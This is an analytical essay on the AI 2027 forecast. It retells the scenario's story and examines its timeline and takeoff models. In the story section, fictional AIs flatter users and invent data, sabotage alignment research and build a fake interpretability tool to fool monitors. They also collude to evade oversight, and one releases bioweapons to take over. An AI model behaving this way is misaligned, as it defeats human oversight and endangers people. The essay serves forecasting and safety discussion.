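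AlphaGo improved in this way, and AI companies had long used early versions of the method for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Kannegieter's objection to Aschenbrenner was that most real work provides no such check. AI 2027 assumes that by early 2027 its AIs can judge quality well enough to grade work that has no single right answer. Without that ability, the method would improve coding much more than research.

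Agent-3 is the story's superhuman coder, as good as the best human programmer at any coding task but much faster and cheaper. AI 2027 treats its 200,000 copies as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster. That is four copies per coder, though a note to the passage gives about eight. Either way, OpenBrain has the equivalent of around a million top programmers, yet the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because experiments still take time to run, each extra coder adds less than the last, and people still have to decide what is worth trying.

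The company then has its new coders build training exercises for Agent-3's weak points, which are research taste and cooperation between thousands of copies. By June the multiplier is 10. The researchers wake each morning to find another week of progress, made mostly by AIs. Few of them can still contribute, but research would go half as fast without any human judgement.

In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Employers nearly stop hiring new programmers. Among the public, 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

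Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to some 15 million copies at human speed. This speeds up AI research only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain has too few chips for all the experiments it wants to run. Aschenbrenner expected a tenfold speed-up from 100 million automated researchers. AI 2027 projects five times that speed-up from less than a sixth of the workforce, though Agent-4's copies are better researchers than Aschenbrenner's calculation required.

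### The memo and the vote

In the story, Agent-3 is already dishonest. It flatters its users, hides failures and sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer during training, but the safety team can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 is worse, because OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a few narrow fields, the training process can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only sound honest. Agent-4 ends up caring about advancing AI research and gaining knowledge and influence, and hardly at all about what people want. It plans to align Agent-5, the successor it is helping to design, to itself instead of to the Spec, and it deliberately does poor work on the alignment research that might expose it.

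When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its results on some alignment tasks improve. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Detectors trained on the model's internal activity also indicate that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, though they are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

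In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

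### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little. This removes the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 now has to align its own successor, Agent-5, to itself. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. The secret project has about ten human alignment researchers, helped by many copies of Agent-3 whose judgement they can't fully trust. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

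OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, with 400,000 copies sharing one memory. The older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The reassured committee gives it more freedom. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. The American president refuses. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent and advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of staying in control.

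In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but AIs in government manage the change so well that the workers are happy to be replaced. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs convince Beijing of the same about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and most government rules are waived. By the end of the year, these zones produce a million robots a month.

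In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms build-up and replace both their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. *AI 2027* describes the deal as a sham, because the two AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. No rival AI remains to oppose it. Consensus-1 waits, because it cares more about certainty than speed and people trust it more with each quiet week. The researchers who had warned of disaster are now mocked. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories, it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

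This ending is hard to test against events, because the peace and prosperity it describes in 2029 would look much the same if the AIs were aligned. By the team's account, the useful evidence is available only in 2027, when monitors can still find signs of sabotage.

### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, it first locks Agent-4's shared memory. Half a million copies that had been sharing their thoughts directly must now message each other in English, which weaker models can read fast enough to search for lies. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, quintupling its expertise. They isolate copies of Agent-4 saved on different dates and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. All the copies claim the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another when pressed for details. OpenBrain shuts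 Agent-4 down after learning that it had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden this so that it could use the knowledge on its successor.

OpenBrain then builds four new models in about six months:

- Safer-1 reasons in English, and OpenBrain does not train it to make its reasoning look good. It speeds up research 20 times, against Agent-4's 70. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it has little chance of carrying them out.
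- Safer-2, ready in January 2028, is aligned. The researchers try many training methods on Safer-1 and read its reasoning after each to see which of the Spec's principles it has really adopted.
- Safer-3 follows in February and has a multiplier of 200. Humans can no longer read its thoughts, but Safer-2 can.
- Safer-4, in April, is superintelligent. AIs have written most of the evidence that it is safe, and if they are wrong, nobody will find out until it is too late.

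Superintelligence therefore arrives only four months later than in the race ending. OpenBrain still loses its lead over DeepCent. It regains the lead because the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The people in charge get alignment right and keep racing, but Lifland told Filan that even in this ending they could not be very confident that things would go well.

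The arms race continues until July 2028, when DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits it is misaligned and offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives its own government a cover story. The two countries sign a public peace treaty and start replacing their chips with new ones that can only run a treaty-enforcing AI, again named Consensus-1. The committee gives both candidates in the 2028 presidential election similar access to AI advice, and the vice president wins.

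The world that follows is rich and unequal. By 2029 it has fusion power, cures for many diseases, a basic income and trillionaires. Around 2030, protests in China lead to a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that the AIs on both sides have been planning for years. Democratic elections follow. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

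The hopeful ending is hopeful mainly about alignment, and the AI Futures Project leaves open who rules afterward. In 2028 the Oversight Committee controls the AIs and could use them to end democracy. Some members might block a power grab by going to Congress or the press, after which control could spread from the committee to Congress and eventually to the public. Alternatively, ambitious members might purge their opponents and keep power indefinitely, perhaps while holding sham elections. The team considers both outcomes plausible and thinks the members would probably have settled the question among themselves in 2028, before outsiders knew of it. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander was gloomier about who ends up in charge if alignment works. He expected a few dozen technology magnates and officials, too divided to be crushing dictators, whose rule people could still fairly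 call "technofeudalism".

### A forecast, with the recommendations left for later

The team repeatedly told readers not to take either ending as advice. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and Kokotajlo and Lifland added in their notes that the authors hope the events they describe won't happen. The team thought slowing down was a better choice than racing, but did not endorse much of what happens after either vote. It said the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. It also thought many people, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to be aiming for something like that ending, and it asked the companies to write down in ten pages what they expected to happen instead.

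The authors also did not claim to be equally confident in every part of the story. The part set from October 2027 onward required them to predict the strategy of AIs smarter than people, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Kokotajlo wrote in an introduction, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Manuel, that he hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". The team also planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

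AI Futures Project later published an alternative scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It drops the assumption that one American company dominates, because several seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of that year. In the new scenario, two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, and the shutdown of Agent-4 in the slowdown ending is also reconsidered. The group did not release the recommendations it had promised until July 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

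## How AI 2027 dated the first superhuman coder

In AI 2027, the events after March 2027 depend on Agent-3, the first superhuman coder. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the story, Lifland and METR's Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a real company would build a superhuman coder. They also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates.

Lifland and Jurkovic count an AI system as a superhuman coder if a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers, for example, would be able to run 15,000 of these agents. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

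They used two methods. Both assume that no war, pandemic, government slowdown or serious supply-chain disruption gets in the way.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

For the first method, Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's trend until AIs could do tasks as long as those a superhuman coder must handle. They started from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. They used an 80% success rate rather than METR's headline 50% because current AIs have more uneven skills than people, but Lifland called the choice "highly uncertain".

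They disagreed widely about how long the tasks had to be. Lifland thought an AI would have to handle real projects that take the best engineers about six months. He then converted this to METR's scale, on which horizons look longer than they would in a real job because METR's tasks are tidier and its testers were often new to the code. His adjusted median was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. He noted that METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure. The AI Futures Project thinks their horizon is so short because people won't spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. These figures are in working time, so a month is about 160 hours and a year 2,000.

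Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9. METR's doubling time had fallen from seven months to three and a half since 2024, though on only a few models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, it was about two and a half months.

Reaching Jurkovic's median target of 256 hours, or roughly a month and a half of work, takes ten doublings from 15 minutes. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 45 months, so an AI that starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 reaches the target in December 2028. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the tenth takes only 1.7 months. All ten then take 29 months, which brings the date forward to August 2027.

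| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date with constant doublings | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

The dates in the last column barely depend on the horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter, even infinitely many doublings take 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so an AI would reach any horizon by December 2028. If doublings don't get shorter, the same uncertainty about the required horizon moves the date by about five years.

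The choice between the two curves therefore matters a lot. Lifland gave a 45% probability to constant doubling times, 45% to doubling times that get shorter (superexponential growth) and 10% to doubling times that get longer. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland told Filan that he had thought superexponential growth more likely, but saw little evidence for it and knew that many people disagreed, so he weighted it about equally with constant doubling times. For the superexponential case, he made each doubling 10% shorter than the last because that seemed "roughly reasonable".

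The argument for superexponential growth is mostly conceptual. The AI Futures Project argued in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that AIs train mainly on very short tasks because those are quick to run and easy to grade. A company can have a model predict the next word a billion times, but playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. People complete long projects by planning, keeping track of progress and recovering from mistakes, and these skills work at almost any length. Going from a hundred-year task to a five-hundred-year one should therefore require fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. If so, later doublings of task length should come more easily.

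This is plausible, but a forecaster can't tell from it when the speed-up begins or how strong it is. The faster doubling since 2024 might be the start of the speed-up. Kwa and colleagues said the change was hard to distinguish from noise. They thought training models on long tasks for the first time might have given companies a one-time boost, but was more likely to raise the growth rate.

Lifland and Jurkovic then made three adjustments. They added about four months for AIs to become fast and cheap enough to meet their definition, and subtracted about five weeks because companies have better models internally than they release. The largest adjustment accounted for AI speeding up its own development. They estimated that a superhuman coder would multiply the speed of algorithmic progress by 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland), and assumed this multiplier would rise gradually from its 2025 level,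 barely above 1, as AIs approached the target. Because the multiplier applies only to algorithms, a multiplier of 5.5 makes overall progress 3.25 times as fast.

Adding Jurkovic's median figures to the example, and letting the multiplier rise from 1.1 to 5.5 as in the April 2025 code, shortens the climb by about two-fifths. The run with constant doublings then ends around July 2027 instead of early 2029, and the superexponential run ends in the autumn of 2026. Without help from AI or superexponential growth, his median figures don't produce a 2027 date. Both assumptions were judgement calls, and the code overstated AI's help. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that a bug in how the code phased in that help had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

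### From a benchmark to the real job

Lifland trusted the second method much more because it accounts separately for the difference between passing tests and doing an engineer's job. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, such as making code for AI chips run faster or training a small model to answer questions. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one that models could pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

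Human experts had a median score on the benchmark of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, counting only the best of many attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts and which they thought was roughly the best human's average score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while those of Lifland and FutureSearch extended to January 2031.

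An AI that reaches 1.5 still can't replace a company's engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic divided the remaining difference into seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 rate of progress. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. The FutureSearch figures combine estimates from two of its forecasters.

| Gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
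|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague goals and no supplied tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
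| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |

AI 2027 calculated the first gap from time horizons. It guessed that an AI that saturates RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, and would need a horizon of two to four weeks to start on difficult projects. That is about five doublings, which take 15 months at roughly three months each. Lifland's simulation gave a median of 18 months because its range is so lopsided.

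The estimates for the other gaps rest on much less data and are rougher. To estimate the gap between tasks with tests and tasks without them, Lifland started with how much worse models would do if they could no longer submit many attempts and keep the best. He scaled that up because real work is vaguer than a task without the extra attempts, then down because AIs that handle huge projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, multiply the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the result because it "seems roughly right".

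A simulation adds up the gaps and speeds up progress as AIs improve. It also correlates the sizes of the gaps, so a run with one large gap tends to have others. By the same rough calculation as before, Jurkovic's 33 months of progress would take about 20 calendar months. If AIs saturate RE-Bench in early 2026, the first superhuman coder would then arrive in autumn 2027. His simulation gave a median of October 2027.

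The two methods are not fully independent, because both use METR's doubling times, the same weights on superexponential growth and the same estimates of how much AI speeds up research. An error in any of these would shift both forecasts in the same direction.

### Why FutureSearch expected it later

FutureSearch gave a later date because it expected the work beyond the time-horizon gap to take longer, Schwarz explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*. It estimated 12.7 months for the gap itself, less than Lifland or Jurkovic did, so its later date doesn't come from doubts about METR's trend. Schwarz also praised the other forecasters' method.

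The biggest disagreement was about feedback. Like Kannegieter, Schwarz doubted that skill at tasks a person or a program can grade would carry over to work that is hard to check. He reasoned that if a task takes a person six months, the company might need about six months to produce good examples of it or check the AI's work. His team therefore added 14 months to the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates.

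Jurkovic's own evidence supports Schwarz here. He estimated that best-of-many scoring was worth four to eight months of progress and accounted for about a third of the gap, which implies a gap of 12 to 24 months. FutureSearch's estimate of 18 is in the middle of that range. Jurkovic then halved the range, because he thought AIs able to do very long projects would already have solved much of the problem, and lowered it again to three months because training on easily graded tasks might generalise. In METR's data, models' performance on messy tasks lagged their performance on clean ones by about 15 months for tasks of under an hour, and by seven months for longer tasks, which Jurkovic thought more representative. Three months is an optimistic estimate, and Lifland conceded that he and others had repeatedly seen AIs do surprisingly well on easily checked tasks with less effect on real work than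 they expected.

Schwarz's other reasons concerned particular gaps. Lifland assumed that the size of codebase AI could handle would grow along a trend, like task length. FutureSearch added eight months because it thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of problem, for which companies might have to invent new training data. It added another seven because it expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland started from Epoch AI's estimate of about fiftyfold. Schwarz's main candidate for an overlooked difficulty was communication. Even when people choose the project, a team of agents has to divide the work and fit the pieces together, and FutureSearch added ten months for problems of this kind.

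Its median from the model was January 2032. It moved this to November 2033 for reasons outside the model, chiefly that governments might intervene, a crisis such as an invasion of Taiwan might come first, a leading company might stumble, or companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

### The computing power it assumes

Any extension of METR's trend assumes that companies will keep adding computing power, because the trend came from years in which they did. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied AI 2027's projections of computing power. He measured it in H100-equivalents, multiples of the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, and projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25 times a year. He got this rate by multiplying yearly growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times) by yearly growth in chip production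 (1.65 times), which is limited mainly by the supply of fast memory and of the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor.

Dean also expected the leading company's share of the stock to rise from about 5% to 15–20%, so that its computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year. He expected it to use only about 6% of this computing power to run AI researchers, because extra researchers would be short of chips for their experiments. Lifland and Jurkovic took the 5% in their definition of a superhuman coder from this estimate.

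Their simulation halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when they thought companies would struggle to keep increasing their spending, and slows the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028. Dean expected a constraint slightly sooner, with chipmakers running short of factory capacity for the silicon itself after 2027 and production growing by a factor of only 1.25 a year. These slowdowns don't affect a run that ends in 2027, but a run that ends a few years later also includes slower growth in computing power.

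Dean's growth rates up to 2027 look cautious, if anything. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts growth in total capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points to roughly fourfold growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### The dates, and why the story kept 2027

The table gives each forecaster's median year and 80% interval for the first superhuman coder. The all-things-considered rows also account for factors the forecasters thought were missing from the models.

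| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | none | none |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

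The three all-things-considered medians are all later than the story's date of March 2027. The modes, or most likely years, were earlier than the medians. Lifland's time-horizon model of April 2025 had a mode of 2026 and a median of August 2027, and his benchmarks-and-gaps model had a mode of 2027 and a median of December 2028. The modes leave out most factors outside the models, such as wars, regulation and business failures, which usually cause delays.

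Kokotajlo had chosen 2027 before any of this. According to Lifland, he reasoned in 2024 that AIs were already very good at nearly everything except long tasks, and that developers had hardly begun training them on long tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. He also couldn't think of a benchmark that AIs would not saturate by about the end of 2027. Lifland had expected broadly superhuman AI in the mid-2030s, but METR's results and his work on the models brought his median forward to about 2031.

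*Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes the scenario's name to simulations that peaked around 2027, but the first draft of the story was more than a year old by then. The simulations did not determine the year, though they showed that it was defensible on the team's assumptions. The team's best estimates of the date are its all-things-considered medians.

Lifland revised both of his models on 7 May 2025, about a month after publication, in response to feedback from Peter Johnson. The most important change was to how they treated diminishing returns. In April he had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast. The May version assumes instead that each doubling of the total research done so far brings the same gain. For example, if a company has done ten years' worth of research at its present pace, the next doubling takes ten years, or five if AI doubles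 the pace. The doubling after that requires twenty years' worth of research, so it takes ten years even at the doubled pace. This change alone moved the median of the time-horizon model 13 months later and that of the benchmarks-and-gaps model eight months later.

The revised time-horizon model also no longer fixes at the start of each run whether growth is superexponential. The chance of superexponential growth now rises as horizons lengthen, which added another five months to the forecast. After several smaller changes, Lifland's medians were February 2029 in the time-horizon extension model and March 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps model. The most likely year became 2027 in the first model, while 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely in the second. Lifland said these changes lengthened his forecasts "noticeably but not greatly", but an 18-month delay is long in a scenario where AIs go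 from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months. Further criticism followed from June, and the team replaced both models at the end of the year.

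## How AI 2027 went from automated coding to superintelligence in months

Lifland and Jurkovic's models stop at the first superhuman coder, and the story reaches superintelligence only nine months later. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give their reasons for that pace in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to the story. They assume that the coder arrives in March 2027 and that training computation stays fixed from then on, so all further progress has to come from better software. For each step toward superintelligence, they estimate how long people alone would need and how much AIs would speed up the work.

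### Four milestones and a sum

A superhuman coder carries out experiments that people choose, while a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also chooses them. A SAR does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the typical one, measured in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the typical researcher's, the SIAR's work is worth nine times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best professional in every cognitive task.

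| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Forecast date (80% interval) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 (1.5–10) | March 2027, assumed | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 (2.3–380) | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) | November 2027 |
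| ASI | 2,000 | none | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) | December 2027 |

The step from SAR to SIAR shows how decades become months. People alone would need 19 years. With a constant multiplier of 25 the work would take nine months, and with a constant 250 it would take four weeks. The multiplier actually climbs from 25 to 250 along the way, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that they interpolate exponentially. If each equal slice of the work raises the multiplier by the same factor, it stands at about 79 halfway through, and the calendar time is:

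(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) = 0.76 × 0.39 ≈ 0.30 years

That is about three and a half months, matching the reported 0.3 years. (If the multiplier instead rose exponentially with calendar time, the step would take only ten weeks.) By the same formula, the 95 years from SIAR to ASI take 0.16 years, or just under two months, which also matches the reported figure. The four years from coder to SAR take nearly five months, and the 15% chance that this step takes no time lowers the median to about four months.

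The reported medians for the three steps add up to nine months, which leads to the story's date of December 2027 for superintelligence. The simulation's median is later, April 2028, because each step can run over its median by far more than it can come in under it.

The intervals matter more than the medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not have time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so the intervals in calendar time reflect only uncertainty about the human-only years. For the step from SAR to SIAR, an interval of 2.3 to 380 human-only years becomes two weeks to about six years. (They print the upper end as 56 years, probably a misprint for 5.6, since their interval for the date ends in 2034.) For the last step, the interval runs from a few days to more than a century. They think the million human-only years behind the upper end is probably too high, but say that software progress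 on fixed hardware could conceivably slow down that much. So even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their model would give at least a 10% chance of no superintelligence this century.

### The human-only years

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases for the step from coder to SAR. The first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher (15%). It might need new training exercises that use no more computation than the old ones (25%, about two years), or exercises that use much more (30%, about five years). Or gaining the missing skill might require solving a scientific problem, such as how to learn from little data (30%, also about five years). They estimated years rather than decades for the scientific problem because the field took about a decade to go from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a far more data-efficient game-playing program.

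Their 19-year estimate assumes that each doubling of total research brings the same gain, a rule Lifland later built into his coder forecast. They also assume that when AI first matches a typical researcher at the company, the field will have done ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need five more years to reach a SAR. That raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years.

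The result depends heavily on the five-year guess. If that first stretch takes ten years, the total doubles from 10 to 20 and must then quadruple to 80. That puts SIAR 60 human-only years away instead of 19, and at the same multipliers the step takes 11 months.

The estimate for the last gap is the least certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superintelligence is about one and a half such jumps beyond SIAR. Half a jump of that is for extending the AI's skill from AI research to every other field, because they think most of the skill transfers. When the team replaced the model in December 2025, it added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

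### The multipliers

A superhuman coder makes coding perhaps 100 times faster, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to make research only five times faster. They get this figure by multiplying their guesses for several effects. A company could give all its chips to one team at a time, because the chips would no longer sit idle while the team writes code (1.5 to 3 times faster). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer of them on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each one (1.1 to 1.5). Identical copies of the coder share blind spots, which reduces the speedup by up to a fifth. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

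The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They rejected that as too high and relied on surveys instead. In one calculation, every researcher works 30 times faster with the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computation per hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers in an informal poll had said that a tenfold cut in computation would slow them to a median of 0.6 of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4, because researchers at the leading companies depend more on chips. They extended it to a thirtyfold cut, got 0.22 and concluded that researchers working 30 times faster would make progress about seven times faster. (The formula in their footnote gives 0.26, so the answer should be nearer eight.)

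AI 2027 then multiplies by 3 for 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and by roughly a half for lost diversity, which gives 26. The 2.5 comes from eight friends of the forecasters who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed with its typical researchers, and 2.5 is the square root of that.

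Another calculation starts with estimates from five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They expected overall progress to speed up about fivefold if they had 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this, because only half of progress comes from software, and multiply by the same 2.5 to get 24. They were surprised that the two results agreed so closely. But both calculations use the 2.5, which came from the same eight friends, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

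These calculations also quantify how much the shortage of chips holds Agent-4 back in the story. A company with superhuman AI researchers has 900 times the labour (30 times as many workers, each 30 times faster), all of it as good as its best researcher, but makes progress only 25 times as fast. Agent-4's copies do the work of 15 million people, while OpenBrain has about 1,700 human researchers, based on the supplement's figures. Agent-4 therefore provides roughly 9,000 times the labour but makes progress only 50 times as fast.

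Beyond the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland think nearly all the gain comes from research taste. Their eight friends estimated that taste alone accounts for a factor of 3.25 between typical and best researchers. SIAR is two such steps up, a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, they reduce a calculated factor of nearly 18 to 8 because they expect diminishing returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000. This assumes that taste keeps improving well past the best human. They argue, reasonably, that the range of human ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top, but this is little evidence of how far the range continues.

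Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working without AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). FutureSearch's forecasters estimated 11.5 years, but expected the step to take a full year even with AI's help. That implies an average speed-up of about 12, while the supplement's figures imply 64. FutureSearch's later date therefore reflects doubts about how much AI would speed up the research, rather than about how hard the problem is.

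### The slowest step

The best-known objection came from Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he pointed out that the supplement's estimates for humans working alone add up to more than a century, while the AIs finish the same work in about a year. Aschenbrenner had already accepted that the work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI did 99% of AI research 1,000 times faster and people did the other 1% at their current pace, progress would be 91 times faster, well short of 250. For a multiplier of 2,000, less than 0.05% of the work could remain at human speed, or about one hour in a researcher's working year.

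Besides experiments, building a model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Newman expected some of this work to resist automation, and he called a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection".

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, arguing that people can make up for a slow step by doing another one better. In their example, writing the code for experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, but AI can still triple progress by choosing experiments that are three times as valuable. Newman answered that research is not a simple product of two factors, and that AI will probably develop good judgement about experiments late.

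The better reply came in the discussion under his post. By definition, a SAR does the best researcher's whole job 30 times faster, including whichever skill is hardest to automate, so no step is left at human speed. Even if the AI is only as good as a person at the hardest 1% of the work, it does that 1% 30 times faster, which raises the limit on the overall speedup from 100 to 3,000. Kokotajlo wrote that the analysis "stands firm". Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

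He replied that if a SAR has to be good at everything that goes into building better models, it is close to a general superhuman worker, and 1.5 to 10 human-only years looks short for getting there from a coder. The objection therefore still stands, but it now applies to the human-only years instead of the multipliers. Lifland also said that data collection should be treated separately, so the SAR definition does not cover one of the slow steps on Newman's list. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect AI-generated data to fill that gap.

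In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman gave a possible breakdown of a 2,500-fold speed-up, his figure for the end of the story. AIs could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that spoil half of them and use 25 times less computation for each. Any one of these would be remarkable. The last would largely remove the shortage of chips for experiments, which is the one bottleneck that the milestone definitions leave in place.

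### Whether thinking can replace chips

Economists describe this bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and experiment computation matter equally, and a company gets 900 times the labour but no more chips. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 240-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase stays below 2-fold however many AI researchers the company adds.

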